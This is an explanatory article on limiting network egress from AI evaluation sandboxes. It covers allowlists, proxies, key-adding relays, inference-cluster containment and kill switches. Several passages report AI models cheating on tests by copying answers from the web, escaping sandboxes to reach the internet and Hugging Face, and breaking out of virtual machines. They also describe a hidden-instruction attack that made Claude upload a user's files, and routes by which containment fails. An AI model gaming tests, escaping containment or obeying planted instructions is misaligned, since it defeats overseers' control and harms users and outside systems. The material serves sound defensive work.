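# Network egress controls for AI evaluation environments: allowing only the model API and package registries

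## How a sandbox's network access is limited

Network egress controls are rules that limit which outside computers a program may contact. An AI agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as a command line, over many steps. When evaluators test an agent, its commands run on an isolated computer called a sandbox, and egress controls restrict the network traffic leaving it. Evaluators rarely want to give an agent the whole internet, but they often cannot block the network entirely, because ordinary programming depends on downloading other people's code. A common policy blocks everything except the model API, which is the service through which the model answers, and a package registry, which is a public index from which programmers download software packages. Python's registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index.

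### One coding task and its connections

To have an agent repair a small Python program whose tests fail, an evaluator starts a harness, the program that passes text between the model and its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, a description of the available tools and some facts about the working directory. It then sends the prompt as an HTTP request to the model API, the network address through which a harness exchanges text with the model. The inference cluster behind that address consists of the GPU servers that hold the model's weights and produce its output. The harness connects to the model API again at every step of the task.

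The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is text that names a tool, such as the command line, and gives its input, such as an instruction to run the tests. The model only proposes the call, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains, and other software has to execute it. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model API again. Anything the agent reads in the sandbox therefore also goes to the model's provider.

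Suppose the tests stop because the library Beautiful Soup is missing. The model proposes `pip install beautifulsoup4`, and now the sandbox itself needs the network. The installer, pip, uses a DNS server to look up the numeric address of `pypi.org`, then fetches a page from that host that lists the library's files. The files are on a different host, `files.pythonhosted.org`, as the Beautiful Soup links in the sample page in PyPI's *Legacy API* show. pip looks up that host's address too and downloads the library from there. The agent runs the tests again, they pass, and the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

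The sandbox must also reach the model API if the harness runs inside it. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps the harness outside and sends commands into the sandbox, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents as a security feature. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the same layout for Hawk, the evaluation platform used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A trusted process makes every call to the model, and the sandbox has neither a key for the model API nor its address. Coding agents for everyday use often run entirely inside the sandbox, including the harness. The sandbox's rules must then allow access to the model API, and Docker's *Network policies*, the manual for one such sandbox product, warns that allowing only package sites would cut the agent off from its model.

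Provider-side tools, such as web search run on the model provider's servers, make connections that do not pass through the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* notes that turning off a sandbox's network in Inspect does not affect these tools. Some providers apply the sandbox's network limits to them as well. Under the "limited" setting in Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the list of hosts that the sandbox may reach also applies to Anthropic's search and page-fetching tools.

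### Why evaluators limit egress

One reason to limit a sandbox's network access is to protect systems outside the test. UK AISI says its main concern at present is that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it also tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Outsiders can steer an agent too. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a bug report with a hidden command in it. An agent that follows the report sends part of the project's change history to a stranger's server.

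Evaluators also limit egress so that scores measure ability, since an agent that can search the web may look an answer up instead of working it out. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, discusses cases from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag. GPT-5 used the download tool curl to find an online write-up of an exercise and submitted the flag printed there. The chart that NIST, CAISI's parent body, published with the post shows three such instances for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. These instances are few, but a copied flag earns the same mark as one found by skill, and CAISI had to analyse transcripts to tell them apart. Agents could take the same shortcut on SWE-bench Verified, where they must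 fix real past faults in open-source libraries, because the corrected code is usually public, sometimes in the package registry itself.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that recent models' common tactics in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the target. A single network rule does not always prevent both. For example, allowing downloads but blocking uploads gives outside systems some protection but does not stop an agent from downloading the answer.

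### Default deny

A default-deny policy blocks every connection except those to destinations on a list, called the allowlist. The alternative is to permit everything except a list of known bad destinations, which leaves open any site the list's maintainers did not think of. Anthropic offers both. Its "limited" setting permits no hosts if nothing else is filled in, while "unrestricted" permits all but a safety blocklist. Docker's *Local policy* lists three presets: Open, Balanced (default deny with common development sites allowed) and Locked Down, which blocks even the model API until the user adds it. Terminology varies, and Docker's older manual calls a policy that allows everything by default "allowlist mode".

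Allowlists for package access vary greatly in length. METR's example for Python names two hosts, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. Anthropic's package manager setting allows 36, including GitHub and other sites that host source code. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex has 71 entries, including `google.com` and `microsoft.com`. All three lists let pip work, but an evaluator worried about a model finding answers on the web would judge them quite differently.

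If a user supplies no network configuration for Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, Inspect generates one with the network off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so UK AISI tells users to add the "no network" line to their own file.

Some operators change the network rules between stages so that the sandbox doesn't need registry access while the agent runs. Codex's cloud service runs setup scripts with full internet access and by default switches it off before the agent starts. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, lets customers change the rules on a running sandbox. Customers can open access for installation, close it while untrusted code runs, then allow access to one storage address for the results. This approach works when the evaluator knows in advance which packages the task needs.

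### What a rule can match

Every packet carries the numeric IP address of its destination, so the simplest rule matches an address or a range of addresses. Such rules work for any protocol, and *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) recommends them for private networks and fixed infrastructure. They are a poor way to permit a website, because many sites share one address. PyPI, for example, uses the content delivery network Fastly, according to an answer in the Python forum thread *What are de IP ranges for connecting to Pypi.org*. A firewall that opens Fastly's ranges for PyPI also opens them for Fastly's other customers. An address rule also doesn't show what the program requests once it has connected.

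Rules on host names are more specific, and a filter can apply them at two points. One is the DNS lookup, where the filter can answer for listed names and refuse the rest. This doesn't stop a program that already knows an address and connects without a lookup. If several sites share an address, the filter also can't tell which of them the program contacts after the lookup. The lookup itself also sends a message out of the sandbox, and Tuttle lists a DNS resolver left available in an otherwise disconnected sandbox as one way containment fails.

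A filter can also act at the start of an encrypted connection. HTTPS traffic is encrypted with TLS, and the client's first message in a TLS handshake normally gives the name of the host it wants in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Vercel's firewall compares this name with the allowlist before connecting to anything, then passes the rest of the traffic through without decrypting it, so it learns the host but not the page or the content. A client can also give one name in the handshake and another inside the encrypted request, which is called domain fronting, and Docker notes that a proxy cannot detect this in traffic it does not inspect. Filters may also lose the ability to read SNI. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, 2025) sets out an internet standard that encrypts the field, partly because so many servers host several domains on one address that SNI is the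 main way left for an observer to identify the domain.

A filter has to decrypt a request to match its path (the part of a web address after the host name) or its method (GET to fetch, POST to submit). An egress proxy can do this. It is a server outside the sandbox that applies the allowlist, and all outgoing traffic must pass through it. The operator makes the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate authority, so the proxy can pose as the destination, read the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real server if the rules permit. For an ordinary allowed host, METR's proxy accepts GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests (the last two also submit nothing) with at most one byte of content. It makes an exception for three code-hosting sites so that an agent can copy a repository from them but cannot push changes back. A decrypting proxy can also add a password or key to an outgoing request,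 which keeps the secret out of the sandbox.

Programs that accept only a particular server certificate do not work through a proxy that decrypts traffic, and METR's proxy does not support WebSockets or HTTP/2. Such a proxy is also limited as a filter, because a program can write data into the path, query or headers of a GET request. The proxy cannot determine what the destination will do with a request, and Anthropic warns that on some sites even fetching an address changes data.

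### Where the rules run

An agent with administrator rights can switch off a firewall that runs inside its sandbox. Docker's *Security model* states that the agent has full privileges within its virtual machine, including `sudo`, which runs commands as administrator. Removing those privileges is a weak remedy, since UK AISI advise against relying on a non-administrator account to contain a capable model.

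An operating system's kernel enforces its rules whatever users try to do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the model as the same kind of untrusted user and enforcing restrictions beneath it, so that they hold even when someone has manipulated the model. Instructions in the prompt do not provide this protection because the model itself has to apply them, and Anthropic's manual likewise states that "Model behavior is not a security control."

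Operators can force a sandbox's traffic through an outside filter in several ways. Vercel's host machine redirects each connection to the firewall, invisibly to the program in the sandbox. METR's main design uses environment variables to direct programs to the proxy. An agent could delete these variables, but a separate network policy blocks every route to the permitted websites except the proxy, so programs that bypass the proxy can't connect. In METR's most restrictive setting, the virtual machine has no network card, and a relay passes each connection to a proxy outside the machine.

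A proxy outside the sandbox can also keep a record that the agent cannot edit. METR's proxy logs the method, host, path and result of each request it forwards, along with refused requests up to a limit. But bugs in a proxy can let requests bypass the restrictions. Tuttle's list of known failures includes an empty allowlist that let everything through and a host name that the policy engine and the proxy interpreted differently.

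### Package proxies

If the allowlist contains PyPI, pip's requests pass through the egress proxy to PyPI's public servers. A package proxy removes that direct contact by acting as an internal server that fetches packages from public registries on the sandbox's behalf and stores copies. BatleHub is one such program. According to its documentation, the operator sets pip's index address to the internal server, which supplies the index page with download links rewritten to point to itself rather than to `files.pythonhosted.org`. When pip follows a link, the server delivers its stored copy or, the first time, fetches one from PyPI.

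The sandbox then needs one internal destination and no public ones. The operator can also control which packages come in, for example by scanning them and refusing some. Uploads can stay off, as they do in velodex, a similar program, until the operator sets a token, according to the manual's *Publish packages*. Another reason to run a mirror or cache is practical, as PyPI's *Introduction* asks organisations that download heavily to consider doing so.

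In exchange, the operator has to run a server that accepts requests from untrusted code and has its own internet access. If a sandbox can reach further destinations through a permitted service, it has transitive access, which its allowlist does not show. Tuttle mentions a trusted package service turned into a relay as one way sandboxes have leaked.

### Six requests under one policy

The following policy allows access to a model API and downloads from PyPI. It is for setups where the harness runs inside the sandbox and the egress proxy decrypts traffic. The host `api.model.example` is a placeholder for the model provider's address, and host names must match exactly.

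```
default: deny
allow:
  - POST  api.model.example        /v1/messages
  - GET   pypi.org                 /simple/*
  - GET   files.pythonhosted.org   /packages/*
```

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `POST api.model.example/v1/messages` | Allowed | Host, method and path match the first rule. The harness is sending the conversation to the model. |
| `GET pypi.org/simple/beautifulsoup4/` | Allowed | The second rule matches. pip is fetching the list of files. |
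| `GET files.pythonhosted.org/packages/…/beautifulsoup4-4.6.0.tar.gz` | Allowed | The third rule matches. pip is fetching the file. |
| `POST upload.pypi.org/legacy/` | Denied | No rule names this host, and the rule for `pypi.org` does not extend to it. |
| `GET github.com/` | Denied | No rule names this host, so the default applies. |
| `POST api.model.example/v1/files` | Denied | The host is on the list, but the path is not. |

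According to PyPI's *Upload API*, publishing tools send new packages to `upload.pypi.org`, a host that isn't used for downloads. An evaluator can therefore allow downloads and block uploads by host name alone, without decrypting any traffic. Anthropic's package-manager list does this by including both of PyPI's download hosts and leaving out the upload host.

A wildcard undoes the separation. Docker's older manual offers a "package managers only" example with the entries `*.pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. By the matching rules on the same page, `*.pypi.org` covers every subdomain but not `pypi.org` itself. Under that policy the proxy would refuse the second request in the table and permit the fourth, the reverse of what its author presumably wanted. (An upload would still need the credentials of a PyPI account.)

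Rules based only on host names would allow the sixth request, because it differs from the first only in its path. Path rules, in turn, can't detect a request for the model API's web search tool, because the harness sends it in the body of a message to `/v1/messages`, which the policy allows like any other. The search then runs on the provider's servers, without going through the proxy. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as at METR and in Inspect, the first rule can be removed, which leaves the sandbox with no route to the model API.

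Docker's newer tool has a command, `sbx policy check network`, that takes a destination and prints "Allowed" or "Denied" before any agent starts. Hawk does not yet test configurations automatically, and METR asks operators to read the final list of permitted hosts before a sensitive run.

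## When the model runs on a remote cluster

The rules described so far apply to the sandbox, where the model's commands run. The model itself almost always runs on a separate inference cluster with its own network and different rules, so even a completely sealed sandbox contains only the commands.

### Why the model is outside the sandbox

Most models are too large for a sandbox. To generate text at a useful speed, the GPUs must hold all of a model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, in memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB, so the model needs at least two such servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some loss of precision, would reduce the total to 500 GB, which fits on one server. The remaining 140 GB would have to hold the working memory for every conversation in progress, which grows as the conversations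 get longer.

Smaller models still need more hardware than a sandbox normally has. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of agents that all run on one model with 120 billion parameters. The GPUs stored the weights at two bytes per parameter, or 240 GB in total, which would fill three 80 GB GPUs and leave no room for anything else. The model uses only 12 billion parameters at a time, which saves computation, but it doesn't save memory because the selection keeps changing.

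Sharing a cluster is also cheaper. Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, and a GPU that served a single sandbox would sit idle during those waits. Zarov and colleagues' system keeps a waiting agent's working memory on the GPU until another agent needs the space, then moves it to the server's ordinary memory. If that fills up too, the system discards the data and processes the agent's conversation again at its next turn.

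Outside evaluators often have to test a model that runs remotely, because the developer of a closed model keeps the weights, which are a target for thieves, and lets testers use the model through an API. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to permit only one outside connection, to the model's API, which makes sense only if the model runs elsewhere.

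### A harness that only sends messages

The harness and the cluster need to share very little. The appendix to *Avalon-M1* describes a "harness boundary" between the harness and the inference server, which is part of the team's training software, Beowulf. The harness contacts the model only as an HTTP client.

At each turn, the harness sends the conversation as ordinary messages with two headers, one identifying the attempt at the task and the other identifying the agent within its team. The server converts the messages into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. It finds the conversation's earlier turns so that it can reuse the work already done on them, and the model generates a reply. The server picks out any tool call in the reply and sends the result back as a message. The harness also reports the agents' rewards, which the server uses for training.

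The server keeps everything else that training requires, such as the exact tokens and the probability the model gave each one. The harness never handles tokens and doesn't directly control the software that runs the GPUs. Any harness that meets the few requirements will work, wherever it runs.

An agent that took control of such a harness could send the model any messages it liked and, during training, report rewards it had not earned. It would not gain control of the weights or the GPUs unless it also found a flaw in the server. An egress rule on the sandbox does not restrict the server's traffic. Zarov and colleagues restrict their sandboxes' traffic with an outside proxy, but the proxy doesn't filter what the GPU machines send.

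### Three arrangements

An evaluator decides where the harness runs and, if the weights are public, who serves the model.

One option is to run the harness outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, and give the sandbox no network access. The harness sends each command through a local control channel, such as the container software's command interface, and reads back the output. The agent's commands can't misuse a route to the model API because the sandbox doesn't have one. However, every package the task needs must be in the sandbox beforehand or come through a package proxy.

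The harness is the exposed part of this arrangement. It has network access and an API key, it reads whatever comes back from the sandbox, and it may run some tools itself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the risk for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A hidden instruction in a file, or a careless approval by a tired user, can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. A harness outside the sandbox is therefore safest if it can run the agent's commands only inside the sandbox.

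Keeping the harness outside also makes the agent more reliable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so it stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to the code. One advantage of the original design was that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic also moved some of Cowork's local tool connectors outside, where the virtual machine's rules no longer cover them, and left administrators to decide which to enable.

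Alternatively, the evaluator can run the harness inside the sandbox. This is simple to set up because an ordinary coding agent can run there unchanged. But the agent's commands can then reach the model API through the same opening as the harness, and if the API key is also in the sandbox, they can read it.

A flaw in Cowork showed that allowing traffic to a model API can also let a user's data out. Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product depends on it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could cause Claude to upload a user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants access to every function at that address. It added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session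 token. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other client's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

A harness inside a virtual machine is also harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software could not see what the agent was doing. The isolation that contained the agent also hid it from that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

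An evaluator testing an open-weight model does not need an outside API. The evaluator downloads the published weights and copies them to a GPU server on an isolated network. Inference software on that server can offer the same kind of HTTP interface as a commercial API, as Beowulf does, so the harness needs only a different address. The evaluator then removes the network's connection to the internet and starts the test. No outside company receives the test's text, which matters if the tasks are secret.

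Serving the model locally requires the most hardware. By the arithmetic above, a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter occupies two eight-GPU servers even if only one agent is using it. Local serving also can't be used to test a closed model. The isolation has to include the GPU server, because a connection left open for updates or monitoring is a possible way out.

| | Harness outside, sandbox offline | Harness inside the sandbox | Open-weight model served locally |
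|---|---|---|---|
| Connections the sandbox needs | None | Model API | None, or the local model server |
| Who receives the test's text | Model provider | Model provider | Nobody outside |
| Main exposure | The harness, with its key and network access | Every function at the API's address | The local model server |
| Main cost | Preparing packages in advance | Filtering the API traffic closely | GPU servers, and no closed models |
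| Who can stop the model | Provider or evaluator | Provider or evaluator | Evaluator |

### Tools that run on the provider's servers

The sandbox's rules don't apply to provider-side tools because the harness never runs them. With an ordinary search tool, the model's reply contains a search call, which the harness either runs or rejects. With a provider-side search tool, the harness only lists the tool in its request. The provider's servers then run any search the model calls for, add the results to the conversation and let the model continue, so the harness receives only the finished reply.

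Evaluators therefore have to switch these tools off in the request or in the account. Leaving a tool out of the request is enough only if the agent cannot change the request, so this works better when the harness runs outside the sandbox. An account setting, where the provider offers one, also covers requests the agent writes itself, if they use that account's key. A proxy that decrypts API traffic can add another check. The proxy Anthropic added to Cowork blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material on a client's behalf.

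If a task requires search, the evaluator can replace the live web with a closed substitute. Zarov and colleagues ran two tests of research skill against an internal index, and they warn that their scores on these tests therefore cannot be compared with published ones.

### The cluster's own network

A model only produces text and cannot open a network connection itself, but the servers around it can. A developer that tests its own models often runs the sandboxes on the same research infrastructure as those servers, so a weakness in a shared service can give an agent access to the internet through that service.

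Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The change was part of a security effort that began in April 2026, for which the company reassigned about 150 product engineers. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to the systems that contain model weights. Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

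Controls on a developer's cluster don't protect a test that runs elsewhere. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left access open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

OpenAI has found it difficult to close a cluster completely. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company removed live internet access for frontier models in training and gave them an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web for practising browsing. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model escaped it through a DNS misconfiguration. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*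 reports that the model reached another company's chatbot.

A second model, which monitors the one in training, detected the contact, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI paused its frontier training from 20 September until 1 October, and *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the pause also covered evaluation of its most capable models.

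During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents built on its most skilled hacking models to look for further weaknesses. The research clusters had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. They found no route they could easily use without the monitors detecting it. However, they broke out of virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between isolated tasks through shared hardware.

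The search used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to several programs that isolate workloads, including gVisor. Zarov and colleagues also use gVisor for their sandboxes, and Anthropic uses it when Claude runs code on its chat website.

OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three layers that contain the models. Sandboxes limit a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet. The strongest models continue to test these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies the new containment to internal evaluation as well as training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier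 model training* reports the company's statement that "most evaluation" can do without the live internet, which leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access.

OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still require outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie. The cluster's perimeter, much like a sandbox's, denies traffic by default and allows exceptions. The stricter alternative is an air gap, a physical separation of the data centres from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. The red-teaming results count somewhat against this view, because the flawed services were outside connections of the kind that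 an air gap removes.

### Stopping a model from the cluster

Remote inference helps with containment because whoever serves the model can stop it. An agent needs a new reply from the model for every step, so it can make no further decisions once the inference cluster rejects its requests, even if it has escaped from its sandbox. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

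In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt individual jobs. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. The job includes this identifier in every request for model output, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To halt a job, a monitoring system sends a termination request with the job's identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests. Researchers can also order a halt. Any job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the job is safe to run.

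A model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop. The delay comes from a cache used to handle the volume of requests, so an engine may briefly act on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

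OpenAI placed the check in the inference engines because they have a few uniform code paths, while research code is decentralised and changes often. A halt therefore works even if the job's own code is faulty or an agent has tampered with it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running after the halt, but without any new model output. Commands that the agent has already started presumably keep running too. The sandbox's egress rules are still needed because a script launched before the halt can go on sending traffic until it finishes or someone shuts down the sandbox.

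The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to intervene, and the time before that decision can be much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work. An agent can run many commands in that hour. Control Room also cannot control models that other companies serve, such as the chatbot that OpenAI's model contacted in September.

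OpenAI's service for customers runs on separate, more centralised infrastructure, and Raj reports that the company could already take down models there. An outside evaluator can end a test of such a model by shutting down the harness or, if the API key has leaked, by revoking it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded, because only the operator of each server can do that.

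## Anthropic's rule: only the model API

A harness inside a sandbox can work with only the model API on its allowlist. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic made that allowlist the default for tests of its models' hacking skills, a month after it disclosed that models under test had got into real computer systems.

Under the rule, a cybersecurity evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox, built to resist break-outs, with no internet access except to the API of the model under test. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation. The same document also covers practices for prompts, live monitoring and testing the sandbox. It makes no exception for package registries, so by default an agent cannot install anything from PyPI during a test.

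Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Its generally released models come with classifiers, programs that read the model's input and output and block prohibited work such as writing malware. Evaluators get models with weaker blocking so that the test doesn't measure the classifiers as well as the model. The practices apply in full wherever these partners run cybersecurity evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic follows them internally. Customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5 are exempt. The commitment is not a law, but Anthropic supplies the models. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of pre-release models and resumed them with the practices in place.

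Anthropic gives two reasons for singling out cybersecurity tests. The tests reward an agent for probing its surroundings and working around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, which makes rare events likely. If an agent left its permitted scope in one run out of 1,000, then 5,000 independent runs would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such case.

When an evaluation of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. This exception replaces the network restriction with monitoring, which must detect a harmful action in time to stop it.

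Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the company's outside evaluators. METR requires a default-deny sandbox for cybersecurity evaluations on its own platform, and likewise allows wider access only if the terms of a test explicitly include it. METR's setup is stricter than Anthropic's rule because the harness runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox can't connect even to the model API.

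### A relay that adds the key

A harness inside the sandbox needs a key to call the model API, but Anthropic's rule prevents it from having access to the key. The usual solution is a relay, a server outside the sandbox that holds the key. Anthropic recommends one in its guide to deploying Claude Code securely. The harness sends the relay a request without a key, and the relay adds the key, forwards the request to the model API, and returns the reply to the harness.

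```
Sandbox to relay:
  POST http://localhost:8080/v1/messages
  (no key)

Relay to model API:
  POST https://api.model.example/v1/messages
  x-api-key: (the evaluator's key)
```

The only harness setting that has to change is the address of the model API, which Claude Code reads from the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. The connection from the harness to the relay is unencrypted, so the relay can read and edit requests directly. An ordinary HTTPS proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to do the same.

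A relay can serve a container whose network is switched off. DNS lookups and direct connections to other hosts fail there, but the operator can still give the container a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data. The relay listens at the other end of the socket, and a small program inside the container passes requests from a local port to the socket.

The relay can also address a weakness of allowlists that Anthropic encountered in Cowork, where host-name rules didn't restrict which account a request used. A relay can discard any credentials that come from the sandbox and always add the evaluator's own. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a relay that does this in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. If code in the sandbox calls a model provider directly, however, the request bypasses the relay and only the ordinary network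 rules apply. An operator who relies on the relay should therefore leave the provider's address off the sandbox's allowlist.

In Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, a worked example from a cloud company, code in the sandbox first tries to connect to a service directly, which the allowlist blocks. It then calls the same service through a relay, which adds the real key. An evaluator could verify a sandbox under Anthropic's rule similarly, by checking that a call to the model succeeds and that a connection to any other host fails. The second check is needed because the first would also pass in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access.

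### Other limits a relay can set

The relay reads every request to the model, so it can enforce rules that a host-name filter can't.

A proxy can limit which API functions the agent can use. NVIDIA's relay accepts only a short list of paths for generating text and listing models, and denies everything else, including file uploads. Path rules also protect the API key, which the proxy adds to requests. METR warns that the agent can read the key if a server repeats request headers in its replies, so the operator should specify the paths on which the proxy may add it.

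A relay can control which model answers the agent's requests. NVIDIA's relay overwrites the model name in each request with the one the operator chose. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a relay in Inspect for coding agents, such as Claude Code, that run inside the sandbox. If the agent asks for a model that the evaluator has not listed, the relay sends the request to the model under test and logs a warning. Claude Code ordinarily makes some background calls to a smaller model, and the model under test answers those too unless the evaluator assigns them to another model. UK AISI advises evaluators not to provide access through the relay to the model that grades or monitors the test. METR's relay refuses models that the caller has no permission to use. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* explains that the relay gives the same response for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so callers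 can't discover unreleased models by guessing names.

A relay can cap spending. LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, gives each key its own budget and rate limit. METR's relay estimates the cost of each supported request, which helps an operator notice unusual use but doesn't stop it. A cap is useful because, by default, any program in the sandbox can call Inspect's relay. The relay can't distinguish the harness from a script the agent has written, so such a script could call the model in a loop without having access to the key.

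Finally, the relay can log requests outside the agent's reach. The log is a good record of model calls but a weaker record of what the agent did. When the harness runs inside the sandbox, Inspect can record the agent's commands and their output only from the text the harness sends to the model, and an agent that controls the harness can falsify that text. UK AISI recommends running the harness outside the sandbox for evaluators who need a reliable record of tool calls. Logs can also have gaps. METR's relay drops log entries rather than slow requests down, though it counts the losses and raises alarms for most kinds.

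A relay has to control provider-side tools separately, because a permitted request can trigger a web search. Inspect's relay blocks these tools unless the evaluator allows them. However, UK AISI notes that most of the ready-made coding agents in the companion package Inspect SWE enable web search by default, so an evaluator who uses one has to turn it off. The relay also rejects links to images and documents, because a server outside the sandbox would otherwise fetch them for the agent.

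### FutureSim: forecasting events that have already happened

A policy close to Anthropic's can also protect the validity of a score. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can forecast world events and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It came out in May 2026, three months before Anthropic's rule. The rule would not cover *FutureSim* because the benchmark doesn't test hacking.

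FutureSim replays the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. The agent has 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister. All concern events after the models' training data ends. On each simulated day the agent can search the news and submit up to five possible outcomes per question, each with a probability. It then calls a function that moves the simulation to the next day. The events were over by the time of the tests, and the answers were on the public web.

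Each agent runs in an existing coding harness, such as Codex for GPT 5.5 and Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.6. The whole harness runs inside a sandbox built with bubblewrap, a Linux tool that restricts which files and network a program can see. The only outside addresses the harness can reach are the model providers' endpoints. Goel and colleagues also disabled the harnesses' web search and page-fetching tools. They do not describe a relay, so FutureSim follows the network part of Anthropic's later rule but not necessarily the part about keys.

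Instead of the web, the agent has 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. They come from Common Crawl News, an archive that stores dated copies of articles and does not alter them. About 7.12 million are available on the first day. The other 244,000 or so, which report the events in the questions, enter the sandbox only as their dates arrive. The articles are in folders by date, and the sandbox shows only the folders up to the current simulated day. The search tool applies the same limit, even if the agent asks for later dates. The agent can't see the benchmark's code, its dataset or the files from other runs.

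The search software could itself have leaked information about the future. It ranks articles with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. An embedding model trained on later news might give higher ranks to articles that turned out to be important. Goel and colleagues chose one whose training finished in mid-2025.

### Why one open connection would spoil the scores

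FutureSim reports how often the outcome an agent rated most probable was correct, and a Brier skill score, which takes the probabilities into account. For each outcome, the scorer squares the difference between the agent's probability and the truth (1 for the correct outcome, 0 for the others). The score is 1 minus the sum of these squares. If an agent gives Germany 0.4 and Austria 0.3 in a question about a ski race, and Germany is correct, it scores 1 − 0.6² − 0.3², or 0.55. An agent that has read the result can give Germany a probability of 1 and score 1. An agent scores 0 for not answering and −1 for giving a wrong answer a probability of 1.

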